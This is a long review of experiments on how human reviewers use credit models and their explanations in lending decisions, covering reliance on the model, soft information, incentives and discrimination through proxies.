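*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) sets three standards for people who use a model's risk estimate. They should predict more accurately than they would without it, know when to rely on it, and treat people alike regardless of race or sex. Green and Chen recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and about loans.

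Almost every way of presenting the estimate made people more accurate, but none met the other two standards. Participants could not tell how accurate they or the model were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. They also used the model in a racially biased way. Luong, Kumar and Lang (2020) were more optimistic. In their experiment, paid participants evaluated loan applications with a model's help, and people and model together could do better than either alone, though only "under the right conditions".

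Cau and Spano's participants gained nothing from seeing similar applications, but the same experiment also tested other kinds of help. One group saw only the eleven facts about each applicant. A second also saw the model's prediction, its confidence, and its accuracy on test data, which was about 83%. The remaining groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: similar applications, a chart of feature contributions, an if-then rule or a set of counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback before deciding the eight that counted.

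Cau and Spano found that contribution charts did not reliably improve accuracy. The p-value was 0.035, above the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals also missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.015, and participants found them harder to understand than the charts. Direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences either.

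The results for the eight applications show how poorly people judged when to follow the model.

| Model's recommendation | Confidence | Correct? | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | High | Yes | 90.4% |
| Refuse | High | Yes | 85.4% |
| Approve | Low | Yes | 71.2% |
| Approve | Low | Yes | 56.2% |
| Refuse | Low | Yes | 44.2% |
| Approve | Low | No | 72.1% |
| Refuse | High | No | 72.9% |
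| Approve | High | No | 85.4% |

On average, 69% of participants followed the model when it was right and 77% when it was wrong. They made the correct decision 52% of the time. Following every recommendation would have made them correct 62.5% of the time, because the model was right in five of the eight cases.

Cau and Spano chose unusually many cases that the model got wrong. If the model had been right at its normal rate of 83% and participants had behaved the same way, about 62% of their decisions would have been correct, putting them 21 points behind the model instead of ten. This is a rough calculation from eight cases, but it suggests that the selection of cases made participants look better compared with the model.

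High confidence roughly tripled the odds that a participant would follow the model, and it made the decision feel easier. But the model's confidence was also high in two of its three errors, and Cau and Spano acknowledge that they had not calibrated it. A lender should check its own model's calibration before showing reviewers a confidence figure.

Everyone who saw the model saw the same stated accuracy, 83%, so the experiment did not test whether a different figure would have changed their decisions. Earlier studies that Cau and Spano review had mixed results. In a speed-dating task, people followed a model more often when its stated accuracy was higher, but in a loan task the stated accuracy made no significant difference.

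Cau and Spano also used a six-question test to measure participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among people who saw explanations, those above and below the median were about equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the task about equally hard. Earlier work had found that cognitive forcing designs helped people who enjoy thinking more than they helped others. Cau and Spano did not use those designs, and they suggest the trait may matter less when a task is complicated. Their results give a lender little reason to select reviewers by personality test.

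### How a contribution chart changes attention

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how explanations change a person's reasoning, which accuracy scores do not measure. They had 607 members of the public play an investment game similar to lending. Each player started with 10 units of money, saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the person had older siblings, and chose whether to keep the money or invest it. Investing returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so it made sense only if repayment seemed more likely than not.

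The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Players first made ten decisions alone. They then made twenty with a model's prediction, and about half of the players also saw bars from LIME showing how each trait contributed to the prediction. Finally, they decided on the first ten borrowers again without help. Players received no feedback at any stage.

From these decisions, Bauer and colleagues estimated the weight that players gave each trait, meaning how much it changed their chance of investing. They isolated the effect of the bars by subtracting one change from another:

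effect of bars = (change in weight with prediction and bars) − (change in weight with prediction only)

A prediction alone generally made players pay less attention to the traits, while the bars shifted their attention to those the model treated as important. The bars more than tripled the weight players gave to competitiveness, which the model treated as a strong sign that a borrower would not repay, and nearly doubled the weight they gave to patience. Players initially gave agreeableness the most weight, but it barely affected the model's predictions, and the bars reduced the weight players gave it by 45%.

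Players who saw the bars also gave the prediction itself 27% less weight, even though both groups guessed that it was right about 71% of the time. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), an earlier working paper on the same game, reports that its actual accuracy was 69.8%. The bars seem to have encouraged players to combine the traits themselves, using something like the model's weights, instead of accepting the model's prediction.

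For a credit reviewer, this is a different risk from over-reliance. A prominent bar for Ms Brandt's short time in the job could lead her reviewer to count that factor twice. Haag cites the investment game as a case in which explanations led to worse decisions.

Some of the effect lasted. When players returned to the first ten borrowers, those who had seen the bars weighed the traits differently, while those who had seen only predictions weighed them much as before. Bauer and colleagues also found that players showed confirmation bias, accepting evidence that fit their existing beliefs and discounting evidence against them, so their misconceptions could survive the explanations or even grow. In the working paper, how far people changed their beliefs also depended on how much they trusted the model's accuracy.

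Bauer and colleagues chose unfamiliar traits so that players would have few firm opinions about them, but credit reviewers already have many opinions about debt and job changes. A reviewer who distrusts people in new jobs might take Ms Brandt's bar as proof, while a colleague who thinks job changes are harmless might ignore it, so the same screen could increase their disagreement.

Lasting effects also matter when reviewers record a provisional decision before seeing the score. A reviewer who has studied hundreds of contribution charts may have learned the model's weights, including any mistaken ones. Her provisional decision would then not be fully independent of the model, even though she had not seen its output for that applicant.

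### Applicants judging an algorithm's decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The 8,860 participants were ordinary UK adults, not reviewers. They imagined being the applicant in five credit decisions and chose whether to accept or challenge each one, earning money for correct answers.

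Two of the decisions were correct. In the third, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the fourth, it refused someone solely because of a debt collection account, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low card use. In the fifth, it ignored an income of £280,000. The researchers judged which decisions were correct using a simple model of missed payments built from FCA credit data.

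Every group received some explanation. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including facts it had not used, along with the sources of the data and the averages for past applicants. This is close to a basic population panel. A second group saw only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. A third also saw the sources and past averages for those facts, and a fourth saw all of this plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the comparison group's results and the other groups' differences from them in percentage points.

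| Correct judgements | All data | Facts used | Facts used, with averages | With rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

People who were told which facts mattered were slightly better at noticing wrong data but considerably worse at noticing faulty reasoning. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation cancelled the gain on wrong data and reduced detection of the two reasoning errors by 12 and 5 points.

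Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A shorter list of facts may make a wrong entry easier to see. A rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it, when they should ask whether the rule makes sense. The experiment could not test either idea directly.

People were more confident in the groups where they were less accurate. In the comparison group, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the share was four to six percentage points higher in the other groups. Participants in the Shapley audit also became more confident without becoming reliably more accurate.

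Three of the four refusals were wrong, which is far from normal. A participant who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have been right 80% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group except the comparison group. Over 90% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so people were not following that strategy. But the overall averages depend heavily on this mix of cases, so the results for each type of error are more informative.

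Unlike these participants, a reviewer has training, sees many applications and has no personal interest in approving one. Even so, the experiment points to a weakness in any panel that shows only the facts the model used. Ms Brandt's contribution chart has no bar for her type of contract because it is not one of the model's inputs. A line below the chart that reads "Not used by the model: type of contract, savings" would at least remind the reviewer to ask about them.

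### Why the results differ

Part of the variation probably comes from differences in how much more accurate the model is than the person. Suppose a person working alone is right in 55% of cases and the model in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 47% of cases, and the model is right in 77% of those, so the person's final decisions must be right in more than 77% of the disagreements to be more accurate overall than the model alone. If both are right in 65% of cases, they disagree about as often, but the person's final decisions only need to be right in slightly more than half of the disagreements.

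When a model is far more accurate than its reviewers, almost any reason to depart from it will do harm. Some of the results fit this explanation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the participants who beat the model had started out about as accurate as it was on the selected cases. The gap in accuracy may be narrower in a lender's referral band, which the lender could check using reviewers' provisional decisions.

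Most of these participants also had no information that the model lacked. Bauer and colleagues told players that the model used the same ten traits they could see. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, participants had the same eleven facts as the model and could not get more. They could outperform the model only by using the same information better, and statistical models usually use such information well.

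Ms Brandt's reviewer can ask for her employment contract, which is the main reason for sending her case to a person. The experiments leave this out, so they may underestimate what a good screen could contribute. But they also provide no evidence that reviewers would ask for the right document. In the fifth decision of the FCA's experiment, participants could also see the applicant's income, yet even in the best group only 51% challenged the refusal.

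It is less clear how much expertise would help. Participants in the loan experiment rated their familiarity with loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average, and an experienced underwriter might notice an implausible figure that these participants would miss. But expertise does not seem to prevent explanations from changing how people think. Bauer and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 153 property professionals used SHAP charts to help estimate the asking prices of German apartments, and the results were consistent with those of the investment game. The professionals in the Shapley audit were also no more accurate than the other participants.

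Incentives differ too. Cau and Spano paid participants £0.12 for each correct decision, up to £0.96 on top of the £2.70 fee. Participants missed the same bonus whether they approved a bad loan or refused a good one, whereas Ms Brandt's lender loses five times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan. A reviewer's own incentives can be even more uneven, because she may have to explain a bad loan that she approved against the model's advice, but never a mistaken refusal.

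## What happened when working lenders combined reviewers and models

Studies conducted with lenders can observe professional reviewers, real applicants and actual repayments. In most of these studies, reviewers improved on a model's recommendations, which rarely happened in the laboratory. They did so mainly by using information the model lacked or by correcting a small number of its mistakes. Only two of the studies tested explanations, and both used explanations of the model's reasoning, so they provide no evidence on population comparisons or similar past cases.

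### More facts and an explanation together

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian company that makes microloans, or very small loans. The experiment varied how much reviewers knew about each applicant, whether they worked with a model, and whether they saw an explanation of its recommendation.

*Better together: How AI plus people improves some decision-making* (2025), an article from Lu's university, Arizona State, describes the two sets of information. The smaller set had 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The larger set added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and visits to places such as shopping centres and hospitals. Before the company introduced AI, nearly 12.8% of its loans defaulted. The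 article gives three default rates for decisions based on the larger set.

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 10.6% |
| Model alone | 5.2% |
| Reviewers with the model and its explanations | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the model. Replacing the reviewers with the model cut the default rate by 5.4 percentage points, and bringing them back with explanations cut it by another 2.1. Lu and Zhang found that reviewers improved on the model's results only when they had both the extra facts and the explanations.

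Lu and Zhang think that seeing 72 facts with an explanation made reviewers reconsider the case. A reviewer would connect a fact highlighted in the explanation with others the model had neglected, and sometimes correct the model's mistake. For example, an explanation might highlight a sudden fall in an applicant's spending, and the reviewer might then notice several hospital visits in the same month. With only 12 facts there is less to connect, and with 72 facts and no explanation it is hard to know where to start.

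The default rate is an incomplete measure of success, though, because a lender can lower it by approving fewer people. The model alone could probably reach 3.1% with a stricter cut-off, so the comparison is fair only if the reviewers approved about as many applicants as the model did. Lu and Zhang report that the 2.1-point gain was statistically significant, but the university's article doesn't give the number of loans, so a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval for it.

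### When showing the rationale did harm

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied the same two factors in a field experiment on loan applications. Across four conditions, reviewers had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not.

Lu explains on his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, that reviewers first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The final decisions were better than those of either the reviewers or the algorithm alone, a result called complementary performance. Wang, Zhang and Lu counted both correct approvals and correct refusals, so a reviewer could not do well just by refusing more people. Because of selective labels, however, this measure depends on how the researchers learned or estimated whether refused applicants would have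 repaid.

The rationale increased the benefit of reviewers and models working together when reviewers had rich information and reduced it when they had limited information. The second result matters for Ms Brandt's lender because her model uses four facts, which her reviewer can read in a few seconds without a chart to point out the important ones. But her reviewer can also ask for documents, so her case may be less like the limited-information condition than the number of facts suggests.

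The gains may depend on reviewers deciding before they see the score, so a lender that shows it at the start might not get the same result.

### Rationales that contradict themselves

Wang, Zhang and Lu found that reviewers whose way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but that this difference did not improve the joint decisions. Contradictions within the algorithm's rationale did improve them. Reviewers overrode the recommendation more often when the rationale was inconsistent, and these overrides were more likely to be right.

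If a model recommends refusing an applicant and highlights a high income and a clean payment record as its main factors, a reviewer can see that something is odd without predicting whether the applicant will repay. The laboratory study by Kim and colleagues found a similar but modest effect. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves.

Such a contradiction is more likely with boosted trees or a neural network than with Ms Brandt's model, in which each weight has a fixed sign. It is normal for the bars on her chart to point in both directions.

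In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from relatively few cases. Showing reviewers the rationale did not make them disagree with the algorithm substantially more often, but it made their overrides more selective. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The overrides mainly led to approvals for good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of risky approvals.

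When asked in the same interview how he had encouraged disagreement, Lu said the researchers had varied whether reviewers could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals. The experiment therefore shows what happened when reviewers saw the rationale, although the interview's introduction says loan officers did better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations. Reviewers chose when to disagree, so the link between self-contradiction and good overrides is a correlation. Inconsistent rationales might be more common in cases the algorithm often gets wrong, where almost any override would be more likely to be right.

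A lender could still check on old loans whether its model makes more errors when the rationale is inconsistent and, if so, flag such cases for the reviewer.

Lu and other colleagues have since tested encouragement in microlending, in two papers that are under review. In one experiment, described on Lu's research page, reviewers were told in a prompt that they were the primary authority in the decision. These reviewers processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, with no loss of decision quality and no extra mental burden. In the other, reviewers had guidance on taking the borrower's perspective and considering their circumstances, and their decisions became more accurate.

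### Whether the two experiments are independent

The published descriptions of the two experiments don't show whether they took place at separate companies, so the results may not be independent evidence that explanations help reviewers who have plenty of information. Lu and Zhang co-wrote both papers, the same Chinese research grant funded both, and both experiments varied the amount of information and the availability of explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* cites the other paper, but the citation doesn't show whether the two experiments used the same loans.

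An older paper, whose authors include Zhang and Li, used a large field experiment on microloans to test unconventional data. It found that phone use and records of people's movements were the most informative. Lu and Zhang's experiment included both in its larger set of facts. The overlap hints at a continuing relationship with one company but doesn't prove it.

The two papers also seem to describe different kinds of improvement. Suppose a model approves 500 people and 26 of them default, a rate of 5.2%. If reviewers only approved good applicants the model had refused, they would have to add 339 borrowers, all of whom repaid, to lower the rate to 3.1%. Lu and Zhang's reviewers therefore almost certainly also refused some future defaulters, whereas Lu's account of the other experiment emphasises wrongful refusals.

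A lender should treat the two papers as one line of evidence until another team repeats the result elsewhere. A lender in Europe might also struggle to justify collecting some of the data in the larger set under the GDPR, such as tobacco purchases or hospital visits.

### Loan officers before the model arrived

Other researchers have studied what people contribute to lending decisions, whether or not they see an explanation. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, examined more than 30,000 small-business loans that a Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no algorithm to rate borrowers. It randomly assigned each application to a loan officer, who read the file, phoned the borrower and decided how much to lend. Nearly all borrowers paid the same interest rate, between 24% and 25% a year.

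Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. He then calculated what the lender would have earned on the remaining loans if it had lent more to the borrowers with lower predicted risk. Profit would have risen by at least 38%. Because this rule changes loan sizes, Liu largely avoided guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, but he assumed that borrowers would repay larger loans as reliably as smaller ones.

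The model found 147 facts that helped predict repayment. Individual officers used between 25 and 56, and mostly added them up as a simple scorecard would. When the accounts contained striking bad news, such as a large fall in cash flow, officers cut the loan by more than the risk justified. Such news did indicate higher risk, since it appeared in 28.1% of the files of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of the others.

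Liu also measured soft information without reading anyone's notes. For each officer, he trained a second model to predict the officer's decisions from the recorded facts. If that model predicts a loan of 50,000 yuan and the officer lends 65,000, the extra 15,000 must come from something outside the recorded facts, which could be a useful telephone call or a bad mood. These differences strongly predicted how loans turned out, so they cannot have been only noise.

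One benefit of the officers' attention to bad news was that they gathered more soft information after seeing it. In the published version, Liu (2022) describes such news as "red flags" that direct officers to the questions worth asking. A contribution panel could also serve this purpose, although none of Liu's officers saw one. His results compare people with a model, so they cannot show how well the two would have worked together.

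### A slider for the machine's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, randomised how much freedom people had to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether customers will pay late and recommends a credit limit for each. The study covered close to 500,000 customers.

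Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider set to the recommended limit, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation but could still depart from it when they granted credit, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did.

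Costello and colleagues found that after the slider appeared, results improved more in the group that had it, measured by how promptly customers later paid and by their later credit scores. The whole improvement came from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for listed firms or for private firms that used social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model had already captured much of what a supplier might know about those customers.

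Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the group given discretion through the slider took on worse credit risks than the group without it, but also gained more future orders. A supplier may choose that trade-off because it profits from the sale as well as from timely payment, whereas the model was designed for only one of these aims.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that human discretion can improve a model's credit decisions. It doesn't show whether charts can improve them, because nobody in it received a new kind of explanation. The experiment was also short, trade credit differs from consumer loans, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. For a bank, the result suggests having reviewers focus on applicants about whom the model has little information, if the reviewers can find out more.

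### What officers added at a small-business lender

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company whose loan officers made its credit decisions from 2016 to 2020. A model made them alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to decide with the model's advice, partly because a 24% cap on interest prevented it from charging risky borrowers more.

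The model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal and suggest a credit limit, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the case at random to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer sets the final terms and writes down the reasons. At the German banks HIIG studied, by contrast, the analyst who decides has usually not spoken to the applicant.

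Chen, Cheng and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They calculated what each officer added as

added profit (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the model's terms) / amount the borrower drew

Profit is the present value of the borrower's payments, plus anything the company recovered after a default, minus the amount lent.

| | Officer's terms | Model's terms |
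|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 200,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount drawn | 100,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan (assumed) |
| Profit | 5,933 yuan | 3,491 yuan (estimated) |

The officer's added profit is 2.44% of the amount drawn. It comes entirely from lending more, because each yuan would have earned more on the model's terms than on the officer's. The calculation assumes that the borrower would have drawn half as much if the limit had been half as high. If the borrower had needed 100,000 yuan whatever the limit, the model's terms would have earned 6,982 yuan, and the officer's changes would have reduced profit by about 1% of the amount drawn.

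Chen, Cheng and colleagues consider that alternative unrealistic because borrowers with higher limits did draw almost proportionally more. But their calculation leaves out any profit the company could have made by lending the other 50,000 yuan to somebody else. In this example, a profit above 4.9% on that money would have made the model's terms the better choice.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also assume that each borrower would have been as likely to default under the model's terms as under the actual ones. For the loans that the model had recommended refusing, which made up 61% of the sample, they assume that the company would have lent the money elsewhere at the previous month's average interest rate.

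On this basis, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan it earned on the model's. Officers set higher limits, lower interest rates and longer terms than the model did. They increased profit on 57% of the loans and reduced it on the rest, and the average gain was only 0.2% of the amount drawn.

The study cannot show whether officers are good at spotting people who will default. The company almost always recovers the money it lends, so there were too few losses to analyse. Chinese privacy law also prevents it from keeping records of refused applicants. The results cover how much to lend and at what price, but the main question about Ms Brandt is whether to lend to her at all.

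### Soft information, pressure and fatigue

Researchers can use the officers' written reasons to connect soft information with profit. Three research assistants sorted 2,000 of the comments by topic, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on them to sort the rest. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, now complete.

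The table shows how much the officer's added profit differed between loans with each feature and loans without it, in yuan per 100,000 drawn.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in added profit |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 12.7% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Long comment | 25.3% | +366 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +219 |
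| Comment discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +215 |
| Officer approved it in a peak hour | 25.6% | −233 |
| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −385 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | 17.6% | −481 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | 12.6% | −596 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −998 |
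| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,465 |

The positive figures support the idea that officers add value through soft information, but they are correlations. Nearly all the loans in the study were repaid, so a higher limit usually counts as extra profit. An officer who has decided on a high limit may also write a longer comment to justify it, so longer comments could accompany higher profit without causing it.

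Chen, Cheng and colleagues interpret two of the negative figures as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a model's advice even when it is better. One officer told them that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". Officers did worst with borrowers who had several loans. These cases are complicated, and a model that can combine thousands of facts should have an advantage in them. However, the officers may simply have found them difficult.

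The figure for document requests may not count against the advice to check Ms Brandt's card statement. It shrinks to −196 and loses statistical significance once the analysis includes all the other features. Officers in the study were also requesting routine papers such as business licences and bank statements. Rereading everything the model has read takes time and may reflect distrust, but a reviewer who suspects a particular entry has a reason to check it.

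The company may have contributed to the figure for officers who were behind their colleagues by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in a meeting room. Chen, Cheng and colleagues did not test the screen's effect, but a lender that adds a live count of approvals to its review software should expect some reviewers to respond to it.

Soft information may also become less useful as applicants use AI to write their applications. In another experiment listed on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model from none to 75%. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers without any change in defaults. At 60–75%, the applications were so similar that evaluators put in less effort, grew more cautious and made worse decisions. Applicants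 would find it harder to use AI for a conversation like the one at the small-business lender than for a written statement.

### After the lender changed its incentives

Until July 2024 the small-business lender did not formally consider loan quality when it evaluated its officers. From then on it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. The results for the two halves of the year show how the differences in added profit changed, again in yuan per 100,000 drawn.

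| Feature of the loan | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +204 | +787 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1,569 | −306 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer approved it in a peak hour | −1 | −603 |

Once their evaluation depended on loan quality, officers seem to have used soft information more profitably, and favouritism towards people from their own province became less costly. But fatigue and algorithm aversion became more costly. Chen, Cheng and colleagues suggest that when officers had more to lose from a bad loan, they relied less on the model and found the decisions more tiring.

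The new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes. It applied to every officer from the same day, so there is no comparison group. At around the same time, the company also separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds borrowers. An officer who no longer shares a manager with the sales staff might become stricter with acquaintances regardless of the bonus formula.

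## Do reviewers notice and correct discrimination?

One argument for showing reviewers a model's reasons concerns fairness more than accuracy. A reviewer who can see that the model rates an applicant as risky because of her sex or nationality can stop an unfair refusal. If Ms Brandt's chart had a bar labelled "sex", for example, her reviewer could object, rerun the model without that feature, and base the decision on the new estimate.

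For this to work, the reviewer has to look at the explanation, recognise the discrimination, and want to correct it even if the lender might earn less. The reviewer must also avoid adding a bias of their own. The evidence gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

### Choosing not to look

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), the 2,512 participants considered pairs of requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. A model put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the model and lend only to the safer borrower, or override it and lend to both.

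Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the model's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that those whose bonus depended on repayment wanted predictions more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations.

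The difference grew to about ten points in a version that drew attention to checking for unfairness. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes these details as odd or even telephone numbers. Participants were therefore not just avoiding extra reading. Chan interprets the pattern as wilful ignorance, since people who don't know that race influenced a prediction can follow it with a clearer conscience.

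When explanations showed that race and gender had raised the estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to lend to both borrowers. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three quarters of participants still followed the model.

Lending to both borrowers was a crude way to correct discrimination, because it meant lending to someone with an estimated default risk above 90%. Some participants who followed the model may have disliked its reasons but still thought the borrower would default. The explanation did not show what the estimated risk would have been without race and gender. A lender's reviewer would need that estimate to tell an unfair refusal from one that was justified despite an unfair component.

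### Undervaluing explanations

People may also skip an explanation because they don't realise how useful it could be. In a second experiment, which did not involve fairness, Chan's participants evaluated a loan that a model had labelled "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They first said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

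This information reduced the amount participants would pay for the explanation by 25.6%, even though it should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants now had a reason to distrust the label if the gap had caused it, while the certificate mattered much less if something else had. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided participants through the reasoning.

Ms Brandt's reviewer could make the same mistake. If Ms Brandt explains that she moved directly from one permanent post to another, the reviewer might think this settles the matter and not open the contribution chart, which shows how much the explanation matters. Her short time in the job adds 0.45 to her log-odds, and without that contribution her estimated risk would be 12.5%, below the break-even point. If the contribution had been only 0.05, her explanation would not have been enough to change the recommendation.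 Training for reviewers could use pairs of cases like these, since Chan's participants improved once someone had shown them how the two pieces of information were related.

### Proxies

Discrimination is easiest to recognise when the chart includes the protected characteristic. But a lender that leaves sex and nationality out of its model can still discriminate through proxies, other facts that partly stand in for them. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish protected features from proxy features and use the term "indirect biases".

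Suppose the women who apply to Ms Brandt's lender have spent 40 months in their current job on average and the men 60, partly because more women have taken parental leave. The model subtracts 0.01 from the log-odds of default for each month in the job. Although it has no field for sex, it therefore gives the average woman log-odds 0.20 higher than the average man's, or 22% higher odds of default. The estimates may be accurate if women who have spent a short time in their jobs default as often as men who have, but if these women default less often, the model overstates their risk. Ms Brandt's chart would show the same bar of +0.45 for time in the job in both cases.

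Removing a protected attribute from a model can even create a proxy. Suppose a model penalizes every woman by adding 0.30 to her log-odds, and the lender then removes sex and re-estimates the weights. Half of the applicants are women. Half of the women and a tenth of the men work part-time, so women make up 83% of part-time applicants and 36% of the rest. In a simple regression, the weight on part-time work would rise by about 0.30 × (0.83 − 0.36), or 0.14. Nearly half of the old penalty would then apply to part-time work, including for men.

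Just hiding the fact's bar on the chart helps even less, because the model still uses the fact. The remaining bars would also no longer add up to the score, though a reviewer is unlikely to check.

A protected characteristic can also look unimportant even when the model uses it. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) point out in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that adding facts that depend on the characteristic can lower its rank in a chart of Shapley values. If a screen shows only the four largest contributions, sex might come fifth and not appear.

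### An experiment with bankers and personnel staff

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that they knew could discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The 1,411 participants worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The 705 from banking chose whom to lend to, and the others chose whom to hire.

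The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers as a measure of job performance. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing every applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

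About a third of the participants chose without a model. Another third used a discriminatory model, which favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The rest used a "fair" model. The screen showed a grade for each fact, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' conference paper (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), explains that the grades for individual facts came from LIME.

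Participants who used the discriminatory model were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and a table listed its preference for men and Germans. Even so, participants were just as likely to follow this model as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair.

Participants did not follow either model closely, but the discriminatory model still influenced whom they chose. Even when the overall grades favoured one applicant by two steps, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Bankers earned no more with a model than without one. The borrowers they chose returned about 107 to 110 points on average, less than the applicants recommended by the discriminatory model (120) or the fair model (115).

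| | No model | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Preference for women | Preference disappears | Choices shift towards men |
| Nationality | German participants prefer Germans | No improvement | Participants choose Italians less often |

The regression for unaided choices implies that participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man in about 54% of pairs. German participants chose an Italian over a similar German in about 44% of pairs, while Italian participants chose the two about equally often. The discriminatory model shifted Italian participants' choices against Italians more than it shifted those of German participants, who were already biased against Italians.

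Both publications report that the discriminatory model pushed choices towards men, but they differ on the overall effect. The conference paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The main analysis in the longer report describes a weaker preference for women, with a bias against them appearing among male participants.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that banking participants without a model did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age but gave more weight to income. The preference for women that the fair model removed was therefore probably strongest among personnel staff. The analysis of how each model changed discrimination combines the two professions, so a lender cannot use those effects as estimates for its own reviewers.

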